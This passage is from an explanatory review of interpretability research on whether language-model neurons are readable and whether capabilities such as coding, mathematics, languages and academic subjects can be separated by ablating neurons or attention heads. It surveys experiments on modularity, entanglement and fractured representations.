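In the first test, detection, a judge model used a neuron's description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison was random text. This test is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "American places" would separate most passages about Colorado from random ones.

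The second was simulation, in which a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token. Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions, and for strong activations, the simulated values reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. The share of the total damage reversed may be lower.

In the third test, a model wrote new text based on the descriptions. This text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to achieve if the descriptions were wrong.

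Readable descriptions of neurons would not show that neurons are special if any direction in the same space could be described equally well. Tigges and colleagues therefore included random directions as baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute. A random direction mixes the activations of many neurons, so if neurons are natural units of the computation, it should have more modes than a neuron and be harder to describe briefly.

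Work at Anthropic supports part of Goodfire's case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though it could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions.

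### How many neurons does one prediction need?

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron for every token, the larger models needed more neurons than the smaller ones, but a smaller share of their total.

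| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Fully explaining one prediction by the largest model might therefore involve hundreds of thousands of activations, even if each neuron had a clear description. A better way of choosing neurons could reduce that number, because the test keeps those with the strongest activations, which don't necessarily matter most.

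The study also qualifies Goodfire's figure of 7.8%. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. When that expert's neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to stay within the same rise in loss.

The router may make neurons look cleaner than they are, because an expert's neurons process only the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness in those models therefore came from the sorting. This may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

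### Other objections

In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire tested on and proposes harder ones: patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks, and "glitch tokens", which make models behave erratically. Safety researchers want to anticipate how models behave in unusual situations, where a description that works on ordinary text may fail.

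Several well-known researchers were unconvinced by the original essay. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, gives three of their replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. He also thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too broadly, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, since one can know what activates most neurons without knowing how they work together to produce an answer.

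Neurons are also only one part of a language model. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said he considers MLPs fairly tractable but expects researchers to need other tools for attention and the residual stream. Linda Linsefors's *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026) makes a related distinction, arguing that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream than in MLP neurons, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In Mistral-7B, for example, about 459,000 neurons write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 directions can be mutually perpendicular in that space, so the neurons' output vectors must overlap even if every neuron has one clear function.

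Some evidence from image models still favours combinations of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons captured less of what the network does and were harder to interpret. But AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, and Cammarata claims that newer designs have cleaner neurons.

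### A few neurons may matter much more than the rest

An average over all neurons can hide a small group with a large effect. *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity* (Sawmya, Kong and colleagues, ICLR 2025) proposes measuring a neuron's entanglement by the Wasserstein distance between its outputs and a Gaussian, or bell curve. This is roughly the average gap between the neuron's outputs and values from a Gaussian when both are sorted and paired in order. Each linear layer of a language model contained a few neurons with very large distances. These "Wasserstein neurons" gave very different outputs for similar inputs and had a large effect on the model's accuracy.

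The researchers then split each layer's inputs into groups and used separate versions of the neurons for each group. The separate versions were closer to Gaussian, and deleting many of their weights reduced accuracy less. This suggests that the original neurons had been combining several jobs. But a large distance from Gaussian doesn't prove it, because a neuron that responds strongly to one topic and barely activates on most texts is also far from Gaussian. Nobody seems to have checked whether these neurons are among the 2–4% of poles that Cammarata's team could not explain.

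### Would clean neurons make capabilities separable?

Suppose that a model uses four neurons to write code and four to solve word problems, and that each has exactly one job:

- Code: matching brackets, tracking variable names, comparing quantities, ordering steps.
- Word problems: reading numerals, tracking units, comparing quantities, ordering steps.

The lists have two neurons in common, so the model has six in all. If we remove the four that it uses for code, we also remove half of those it uses for word problems. The two capabilities are therefore entangled, even though no neuron is polysemantic. Properties can also be separable when neurons are polysemantic. In the two-neuron network from the first section, both neurons mixed code with calculation, but we could remove either property alone by ablating a direction.

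The new interpretation of InceptionV1 has the same limit. "V shape" describes neuron 4e:55 more clearly than "cats and cars", but if the network relies on the neuron to recognise both, ablating it could still impair recognition of both. Recursive generalization also makes a neuron easier to understand without making its uses separable, so switching off the "diy" neuron to affect one phrase could affect the others.

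Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so one could use them to trace how the model recalled it. But the model may also use such concepts to recall other facts.

Readable neurons are still useful for monitoring and steering. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. Removing a capability is harder when it shares neurons for general operations with other capabilities. A network that can already compare quantities in word problems gains little by learning to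 do so separately for code.

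## Why does training make different capabilities share the same weights?

Gradient descent doesn't reward a network for keeping its skills separate. Whether those skills end up sharing weights depends on the data, the starting weights and the order in which the network learns them.

Suppose that half of a batch of training text is code and half is word problems. The loss is the average of the two losses, and each weight w moves according to the average of the two gradients:

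∂L/∂w = ½ (∂L_code/∂w + ∂L_word/∂w)

Each weight's update is the sum of two terms, one from each skill, so a weight serves one skill alone only if the other skill's term is zero. In the previous section's example, both skills needed a neuron for comparing quantities. The two terms will often have the same sign for that neuron's weights, so the neuron learns from all of the text, while two separate neurons would each learn from half. If the signs differ, the terms partly cancel, and the weight may settle at a value that isn't ideal for either skill.

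### Skills that build on other skills

Some skills are very hard to learn without simpler ones. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) demonstrated this in *On the creation of narrow AI* with an artificial task. Each input has 4 control bits and 64 task bits, and each control bit is assigned its own group of four task bits. When one control bit is on, the network must determine whether that bit's group contains an odd or even number of 1s, a property called parity. When all four are on, it must give the parity of all 16 task bits in their groups. The network must learn from examples which bits matter.

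Of 40 small networks trained on a mixture of the four simple problems and the combined one, 27 learned the combined problem within 2 billion examples, typically within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined problem alone had learned it after 2 billion examples.

Parity is difficult to learn because someone who knows 15 of the 16 bits can still only guess the answer, so a network that has found some of the right bits gets almost no gradient towards the rest. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that already computes the four small parities only has to combine four numbers to get the 16-bit parity. If they are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the total is odd.

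Michaud and colleagues think networks with two hidden layers may solve the task this way. That can't explain the whole benefit, because 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned the combined problem from the mixture, though much more slowly. The team calls the task fairly contrived and notes that many real systems, such as self-driving cars, don't need broad training. But where skills depend on each other like this, a developer who wants only the advanced one may have to train a more general model first.

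In another experiment, the researchers tested whether a general model could be cut down to a narrower one. They trained networks on two families of parity problems that used different bits, then tried to preserve the ability to solve one family's combined problem while removing the ability to solve the other's. They deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first problem, then briefly retrained the network on that problem alone. Retraining often restored some of the network's ability on the second problem too. The result varied with the random seed, and in some networks the same procedure removed that ability completely. Networks trained on identical data can therefore differ in how entangled they are.

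Michaud and colleagues deleted MLP neurons from the language model Llama-3.2-1B while trying to preserve its predictions of Python code. After moderate retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python. If the model had separate neurons for Python, the second method should have worked better. However, they estimated importance with a simple method, and they acknowledge that a better one might separate the skills. They also didn't test what happened to the model's other abilities.

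### Tasks that conflict

When two tasks need different values of the same weight, removing part of a model might improve one of them. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for such parts in three language models with about 3 billion parameters each. For each task, they switched off each attention head in turn and measured accuracy on a set of practice questions. They then tried all 175 combinations of up to three of the ten most promising heads, and tested the best combination on new questions. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the removal.

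| Model | Arithmetic | Yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) | Choosing a continuation (HellaSwag) | Programming (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 70.4 → 83.5 | 82.6 → 84.9 | 75.8 → 77.1 | 50.4 → 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89.5 → 90.9 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 60.4 → 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.0 → 74.3 | 78.7 → 81.3 | 71.6 → 73.8 | 47.8 → 53.0 |

All twelve scores rose, some only slightly. SmolLM3 answered 131 more arithmetic questions out of 1,000, which is unlikely to be luck, but solved only 8 more programming problems out of 500.

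To show how training could produce a harmful head, Nguyen and colleagues analysed a much simpler attention model. It learns two tasks that share an input U, which is 1 or −1 at random. In task A, the right answer doesn't depend on U, so the best weight on U is 0. In task B, the answer includes aU. With a = 2, the best weight is 2. The model must use the same weight w for both tasks, and the squared errors due to U are

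task A: w²

task B: (w − 2)²

The sum of the two errors is smallest at w = 1, where each error is 1. Deleting the weight (setting w = 0) reduces the error on task A to 0 but raises the error on task B to 4, so the total rises from 2 to 4. Joint training therefore settles on w = 1, even though task A would do better without the weight.

Each task also has an input of its own, V for task A and W for task B. Nguyen and colleagues proved that gradient descent from very small random weights concentrates each input's weight in one of the model's three heads, even though the model could spread it across all three. Each input's head is chosen independently and with equal probability. The head for U therefore has a 2/3 chance of not carrying V and the same chance of not carrying W, so the chance that it carries neither is 4/9. If it carries neither, deleting it has almost exactly the effect calculated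 above.

The theorem offers one possible mechanism but doesn't establish that it operates in the language models. It also relies on a limitation that language models don't share. V is present only in task A and W only in task B, so the input identifies the task, but the toy model's output is a plain weighted sum and can't use that information to ignore U. A language model can respond to context, so two tasks may be able to share an input without a compromise. Nguyen and colleagues do cite some evidence of conflict in real models. In 2023, William Held and Diyi Yang found that removing attention heads that cause interference between languages can improve a multilingual model's performance in one of them.

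### What would favour modules?

Biologists have long asked why evolution produces modular networks, such as those in brains and metabolism, when natural selection acts on how well an organism performs. One answer is that organisms face changing goals. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon simulated evolving networks and found that they became modular when their goal kept switching between problems made of the same sub-problems, but not when the goal stayed fixed. A network that solves each sub-problem separately can adapt to a new goal by changing how it combines the answers. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, later reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly. But the simulated gene networks in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* did not become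 more modular when their targets alternated.

Another answer is that connections require a lot of resources. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small networks that received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether there was an object on both sides. In half of the trials, they selected networks only by their share of correct answers. In the other half, they sometimes also favoured networks with fewer and shorter connections.

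They measured modularity with a score called Q, which compares the connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. In its simplest form,

Q = Σₛ [kₛ/K − (dₛ/2K)²],

where K is the number of connections in the network, kₛ is the number inside module s, and dₛ is the number of connection ends attached to that module. Two equal halves with no connections between them each contribute ½ − ¼, so Q = ½.

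| After 25,000 generations | Selection for performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Networks with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |

The team then took networks that answered the old question perfectly and changed the question to whether there was an object on either side. Networks with a connection cost typically adapted in 3 generations, while the others took 65.

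Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly both with and without modules, so selection for performance alone did not favor modular ones. Among the perfect networks, those with the lowest connection cost were modular.

A high Q doesn't guarantee that the modules do separate jobs. The connection cost also raised Q, though by less, on a problem that required information from all eight pixels at once and had no natural division. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in gene regulatory networks* treats sparse connections as strengthening modularity that other mechanisms produce. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), a follow-up to the work on connection costs, found that the cost also led networks to arrange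 their modules in a hierarchy.

Language model training usually includes little of either pressure. Batches mix many subjects, so the overall goal stays much the same, and the loss doesn't penalize connections. Many developers do use weight decay, but it shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of which neurons the weight connects.

Michaud and colleagues tried adding a stronger cost to their parity networks after the initial training. They trained on the problem they wanted to keep and added a penalty proportional to

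R = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²),

where each group g contains all the weights θᵢ of one neuron. The square root matters because the pressure on a neuron doesn't fade as its weights approach zero, so neurons that contribute little disappear altogether. After this treatment, retraining on the first problem no longer brought back the second. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same penalty made deleting neurons less harmful, but it slightly raised the loss, and simply deleting neurons and then retraining seemed more efficient.

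### Are trained networks fractured as well as entangled?

Sharing can be useful. A network that draws faces should probably have one mechanism for symmetry rather than separate ones for the left and right sides. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that conventional training often produces a "fractured entangled representation", in which a network stores one concept as several disconnected pieces and mixes together things that should be independent. They contrast this with a "unified factored representation", which uses one mechanism for each regularity and keeps unrelated regularities separate.

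Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favourite pictures and an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks that drew them. Each network draws one picture by taking the position of each pixel and returning its colour. They took a network that draws a skull, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

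The two networks produce pictures that look the same, but they work very differently inside. In the original, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the picture. The team thinks the order of learning explains much of this difference. Picbreeder's visitors found symmetric shapes long before the skull, so the skull network inherited a mechanism for symmetry, whereas the copy was trained directly on the finished picture. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes a butterfly network and its copy that differ in much the same way.

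The evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but always got the total wrong for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. Kumar and colleagues note that it may have unified the two procedures or may only have learned to handle more cases. The compact core of arithmetic neurons described in the first section, which is active for symbols, code and word problems alike, suggests at least some unification in newer models. However, Kumar and colleagues also cite evidence that models often do arithmetic with many narrow rules of thumb.

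The trained skull network still looked disordered when Kumar and colleagues viewed it along other axes and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. This is evidence against the objection that the network only looks disordered because researchers are viewing it along the wrong axes, as with the rotated factors in the first section. A stronger objection is that training on one picture gives a network no reason to learn that skulls in general are symmetric. The team accepts that training on many skulls might lead a network to a unified solution, but expects fracture to persist on subjects with little data.

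*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that the network's architecture matters too. The researchers repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer and retrained the rest, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining neurons showed clearer shapes and more symmetry. To score the networks, the researchers changed one weight at a time and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. This measure is imperfect, partly because a weight that barely affects the picture also passes. Three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three pictures, and the new method always scored above zero. The score peaked at a particular network depth for each picture, and gradient descent never recovered the original Picbreeder solution.

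Human taste may not be essential. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models chose the pictures. One of the resulting networks drew a skull. Changing its weights altered the picture fairly smoothly, but the weights didn't correspond to neat features such as an opening mouth.

Lehman and Stanley, who helped propose the hypothesis, later tested whether these differences affect subsequent learning in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). For the function y = |x|, they built one network by hand from the identity |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and trained others to produce the same values. They then retrained each network using only positive x, gradually lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raising it again. After 20 cycles, the hand-built network still reproduced the original function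 on negative x much better than the others. In a similar test with the skull, they trained only on the area around the mouth. The Picbreeder network preserved the rest of the face, while the trained copies slowly corrupted it.

The advantage disappeared when the new task didn't fit the network's structure. The hand-built network forgot more than the trained ones when the target was a sawtooth wave, and painting an X on one side of the skull damaged every network. Adding spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks also made them forget more, so extra neurons don't necessarily keep old and new learning separate.

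These tests provide better evidence against entanglement than against fracture. Consider a network that computes

f(x) = p · ReLU(x) + q · ReLU(−x),

with p and q as its only weights. Training on positive x changes p but leaves q alone, because ReLU(−x) is zero there. This network treats the two sides separately, yet it would remember the negative side perfectly. A network with one shared slope would change both sides together, which helps if the function should remain symmetric but not if someone wants to edit one side alone.

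### Separate copies of the same knowledge

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, tested for fracture by giving language models several versions of the same language. The basic vocabulary had 16,384 tokens, and each extra version added another full set, so the same word had a different number in each version. Each text used only one version. Grammar and meaning were identical across versions, so a model could in principle learn everything once and apply it to all versions.

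The models shared much less than they could have. A model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to reach a given loss with eight versions as with one. Perfect sharing would have required no extra steps, while eight fully separate copies could have required about eight times as many. More versions also led to a higher final loss in models of six sizes, from 1 million to about 1 billion parameters.

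When the researchers gave matching tokens the same starting values, the delay vanished, even though training could have moved those values apart. The architecture therefore didn't cause the delay. Gradient descent can keep a shared solution but often doesn't find one from a random start.

Translations helped surprisingly little. Howe and Wingate added examples in which the same text appeared in two codes, and the models soon learned to translate almost perfectly. Ordinary prediction didn't improve with two versions. It did with eight, but the model of about 1 billion parameters benefited only when translations made up at least half of the training data. An extra training objective that directly rewarded similar activations for matching texts removed more than 80% of the penalty with six or eight versions, about 26% with four, and none with two. Howe and Wingate have no firm explanation for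 this pattern, but unifying more copies may free more capacity.

Small models trained on English and Chinese Wikipedia gained only a slight advantage from a common vocabulary over two separate ones, although the words and symbols that real languages share should make unification easier. These models had at most 620 million parameters and trained briefly, so the result may not hold for large models. Howe and Wingate cite 2025 work by Omer Goldman and colleagues, which found that leading models, when answering without extended reasoning, consistently failed to recall facts in one language if Wikipedia contains them only in another.

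In a final experiment, a 35-million-parameter model learned facts about 15,000 invented people. Trained only on biographies, it completed 83.8% of the facts in that format. When it was also trained on the same facts as questions and answers, its biography score fell to 51.5% when each format had its own vocabulary and to 18.8% when they shared one. It answered nearly all the questions correctly in both cases. With the shared vocabulary, the two formats seem to have competed for the same weights without sharing enough knowledge to compensate, so the model was both fractured and entangled.

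Separate copies also make a fact harder to remove. In the models with separate vocabularies, facts learned in one format were almost completely unavailable in the other. If a developer erased the copy of a fact that such a model had learned from biographies, the model might still give the fact in answer to a question.

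## How separable are the capabilities of an ordinary language model?

Researchers can often damage one capability of a language model much more than others by switching off a small part of the model. This works best for human languages and worst for academic subjects such as biology and physics. Code and mathematics tend to get worse together. The models in this section were all trained in the ordinary way, with nothing to encourage modules to form.

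### Removing the ability to code

Attempts to remove a broad skill from a language model go back at least to 2023. In an early one, Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove coding ability while preserving performance on ordinary text. They measured the average size of each neuron's activation on program code and on general text with most of the code filtered out, then scored the neuron by dividing the code average by the text average. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores 6, while one that averages 0.6 on both scores 1. They deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores in the damaged model, and repeated this 50 times.

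Deleting neurons from a version of Meta's OPT with 6.7 billion parameters reduced its accuracy at predicting code by about 35% and its accuracy on general text by 5%. When the reduction on code reached about 80%, the reduction on general text was 20%. Later rounds of deletion therefore did more damage to general text relative to the loss in code accuracy, probably because they removed neurons that the model also needed for general text.

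Separability depended on both the capabilities and the model. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. Pythia was less separable than OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa, which were all trained with dropout, a method that switches off random neurons at each training step. This surprised the researchers, who had expected dropout to make separation harder by creating redundant neurons.

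They also compared MLP neurons with "attention neurons", the individual numbers in an attention head's output. The table gives their largest gap between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text.

| Model | Deleting MLP neurons | Deleting attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

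Deleting whole attention heads worked less well than either.

All of these figures measure how well a model predicts the next token, and a small drop in token accuracy can hide a large drop in the ability to write programs. Suppose a program has 100 tokens and every one must be right. If the model gets each token right 99.5% of the time, independently, it writes a correct program 61% of the time. At 98% per token, it succeeds only 13% of the time.

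### Finding the heads that a task depends on

Whole attention heads looked more promising when Bair and colleagues chose them by their effect on test scores instead of by their activations. Switching off each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B in turn and retesting the model would take 1,024 evaluations. The team needed only 100, because they switched off many heads at once and then worked out which ones had mattered.

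Suppose a model has eight heads and only head 6 matters, so that losing it costs 30 points. Three tests are enough to find it:

| Heads switched off | Change in score |
|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | −30 |
| 3, 4, 7, 8 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | −30 |

Head 6 was off in both tests where the score fell and on in the test where it didn't. Other explanations also fit, such as heads 2 and 5 each costing 30 points. To choose between them, the team used Lasso regression, which finds the effects xⱼ that minimise

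(1/2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|.

Here yᵢ is the score in test i, M is the number of tests, β is the estimated score of the intact model, and Φᵢⱼ is 1 if head j was off in test i and 0 otherwise. The first term favours effects that fit the scores, and the second penalises their total size, with λ setting how strongly. Head 6 alone has a total effect of 30, while heads 2 and 5 together have 60, so the regression picks head 6. This works only if few heads matter and their effects are roughly additive.

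For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 100 tests switched off a random 2% of attention heads, or about 20, so each head was off in about two tests. In one comparison, removing the five heads that the regression ranked highest lowered the score by 48.4 points, about the same as the 47.9-point drop from removing the five heads found by testing heads one at a time.

The count of 100 leaves out the search for good settings. Trying all nine combinations that the team recommends as a starting point would take 1,800 evaluations, more than testing every head once. The method therefore saves work only if researchers already know roughly which settings to use, and the best settings differed between tasks.

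The next table shows how many points each model lost when the team removed the five highest-ranked heads for a task. GSM8K is the set of school math problems from the first section, and MBPP is a set of short programming exercises.

| Model | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Code (MBPP) | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 | 11.7 | 80.0 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.8 | 10.4 | 36.0 | 20.1 |
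| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.8 | 6.9 | 73.0 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.3 | 36.0 | 32.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.5 | 34.9 | 61.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.7 | 49.0 | 21.8 | 17.4 |

The average score on four general tests never fell by more than 3.7 points. Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by about 6 points on GSM8K and 1 point on MBPP, so chance explains little of the damage to mathematics. Removing the heads found with GSM8K also lowered the same model's score on plain arithmetic by 60.2 points, so their effect extended beyond the questions used to find them. The swearing results are less certain, because they rest on 12 prompts and varied widely between runs.

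Bair and colleagues' results don't consistently support their conclusion that larger models localise capabilities more strongly. In the Llama models, removing the mathematics heads cut the smallest model's score by 69%, the middle one's by 62% and the largest one's by 52%. Removing the five rhyming heads also hurt rhyming most in the smallest model.

The low average damage elsewhere can also hide a larger loss on one test. For example, removing the rhyming heads from Qwen2.5 7B lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, by 9.9 points. The detailed results also omit how removing the mathematics heads affected code, where one would most expect damage.

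A task's heads are necessary for normal performance but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, the model performed poorly when the team kept a task's heads and switched off most of the others. Five heads may control whether Llama can solve a word problem, but the model still needs the rest of the network to read the problem and produce an answer.

### Heads that serve many tasks

The search sometimes found heads that nearly every task needed. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and excluded them from the lists before measuring how specific the other heads were. This exclusion partly explains why removing the listed heads from the model hurt performance on other tasks so little.

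Universal heads are usually in the first two layers. The first section described one in Llama 3.1 8B whose removal made the model repeat itself. Without that head, the model answered every MBPP exercise with the same function, which checks whether a number is prime. Removing another universal head lowered the model's score by 47.0 points on code but only 5.8 on mathematics. This head attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text, so it may help other heads by giving them a harmless place to direct their attention.

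Researchers can also mistake the ability to handle a test's format for the knowledge being tested. The team used multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to look for attention heads that support dangerous knowledge. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing a single head lowered the biology score from 64.5% to 23.4%, about chance level. But the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with the same format, also fell to chance, while mathematics and code barely changed. The researchers suspect the head handles knowledge questions in this format. If so, the model may still know the biology but be unable to pick the right option. They found no such head in Llama 3.1 8B, where removing five heads lowered the three scores by only 0.5 to 3.2 points.

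### Languages and academic subjects

*Decodable But Not Detachable* compared two ways of dividing up what a model can do. One division had four kinds of text: English, Spanish, Chinese and code. The other had four subject groups: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. For each neuron, the researchers measured the average size M of its activation on each kind of text and calculated its share

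σ_d = M_d / (M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + M₄).

A neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each of the four categories. One that averages 0.8 on Chinese, 0.1 on code and 0.05 on each of the other two has a share of 0.8 for Chinese. The researchers called a neuron strongly selective if its largest share exceeded 0.6.

None of the 939,008 neurons in three models was strongly selective for a subject group. Yet a linear probe could identify a question's subject from the activations more than 85% of the time. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons were strongly selective for a language or for code.

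For each category, the researchers then switched off the 2% of neurons with the highest share and subtracted the increase in loss from switching off the same number at random. Switching off the neurons for a language, or for code, raised the loss on that kind of text by an average of 1.82 nats in the smallest model and 3.37 in the largest. The average effect on the other three categories was close to zero.

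In its introduction, the paper attributes about 94% of the maximum damage to this 2% of neurons, but in its results it gives 72%. Both figures fit the broader finding that damage rose steeply up to 2% of neurons and levelled off by 5%.

Removing the neurons for one subject lowered accuracy by 0.121 to 0.181 in that subject and by 0.031 to 0.076 in the others, presumably as fractions of 1. Subjects are therefore modestly separable, though far less so than languages, and the paper's description of the damage as flat is too strong. Part of the damage to other subjects came from removing the elementary science neurons, which lowered accuracy in all four groups.

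Low overlap between sets of neurons is, by itself, weak evidence that capabilities can be removed separately. The paper also presents it as evidence of modularity, since no two language sets had more than 0.3% of their combined neurons in common. But two random sets, each with 2% of a model's neurons, would have only about 1% in common. A neuron's shares also add up to 1, so a high share for Spanish leaves little room for a high share for Chinese. The subject sets had at most 1.6% in common, yet removing them separated the subjects poorly.

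The researchers attribute the difference to the tokens in the training data. Chinese and English use mostly different tokens, so they produce different training signals for the weights, whereas texts on biology and physics share most of their vocabulary. This fits Howe and Wingate's experiments in the previous section, where models learned versions of the same language almost separately when each version had its own tokens. But the study of subjects and languages didn't vary the training data, so it doesn't test this explanation directly.

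### Languages and mathematics

The code neurons in that study are the ones from the first section. Removing them lowered GSM8K scores by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did, and by 12 to 32 points compared with the intact models. One possible reason is that some of the "code" neurons are really for calculation, since the code came from MBPP, where many exercises involve numbers.

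Language neurons were less separate from mathematics than the paper's abstract suggests. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the Chinese neurons lowered the GSM8K score by 10.0 points more than removing random neurons did, and removing the English neurons lowered it by 13.3 points more. In the other two models, neither effect exceeded 2 points. The test used only 150 questions and one random seed, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing random neurons raised the score by 5.3 points. The effects of 10 and 13 points could therefore be partly noise, but the drops from removing code neurons are harder to dismiss.

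How researchers choose language neurons also matters. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) compared two methods in LLaMA2-7B. The older method, LAPE, picks neurons that are active mainly on one language. The paper's own method works backwards from the model's output, giving each neuron a share of the credit for the prediction, then picks neurons whose credit is concentrated in a few texts of the target language. The table shows percent accuracy on multiple-choice tests in each language.

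| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Vietnamese, chosen by activity | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Vietnamese, chosen by credit | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Chinese, chosen by credit | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Random, same number as for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

Removing the Vietnamese neurons chosen by activity made almost no difference. Removing those chosen by credit lowered Vietnamese scores a lot, but it also lowered English scores by 10.6 points. For Chinese, the new method did less damage than random removal, although Le and Li describe it as consistently better. Scores on these tests had little room to drop, since guessing would give about 25%.

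Choosing neurons by activity failed here but caused severe damage in *Decodable But Not Detachable*. The two studies used different formulas to choose neurons, tested different models and measured different things, which may explain the conflicting results. *Decodable But Not Detachable* measured how well a model predicts running text, while the other study measured whether it picks the right answer. Most of the Spanish and Chinese neurons in *Decodable But Not Detachable* were in the final layers, where the model prepares its next token. Losing them might make a model much worse at writing Chinese while leaving it able to understand a question.

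### Kinds of reasoning

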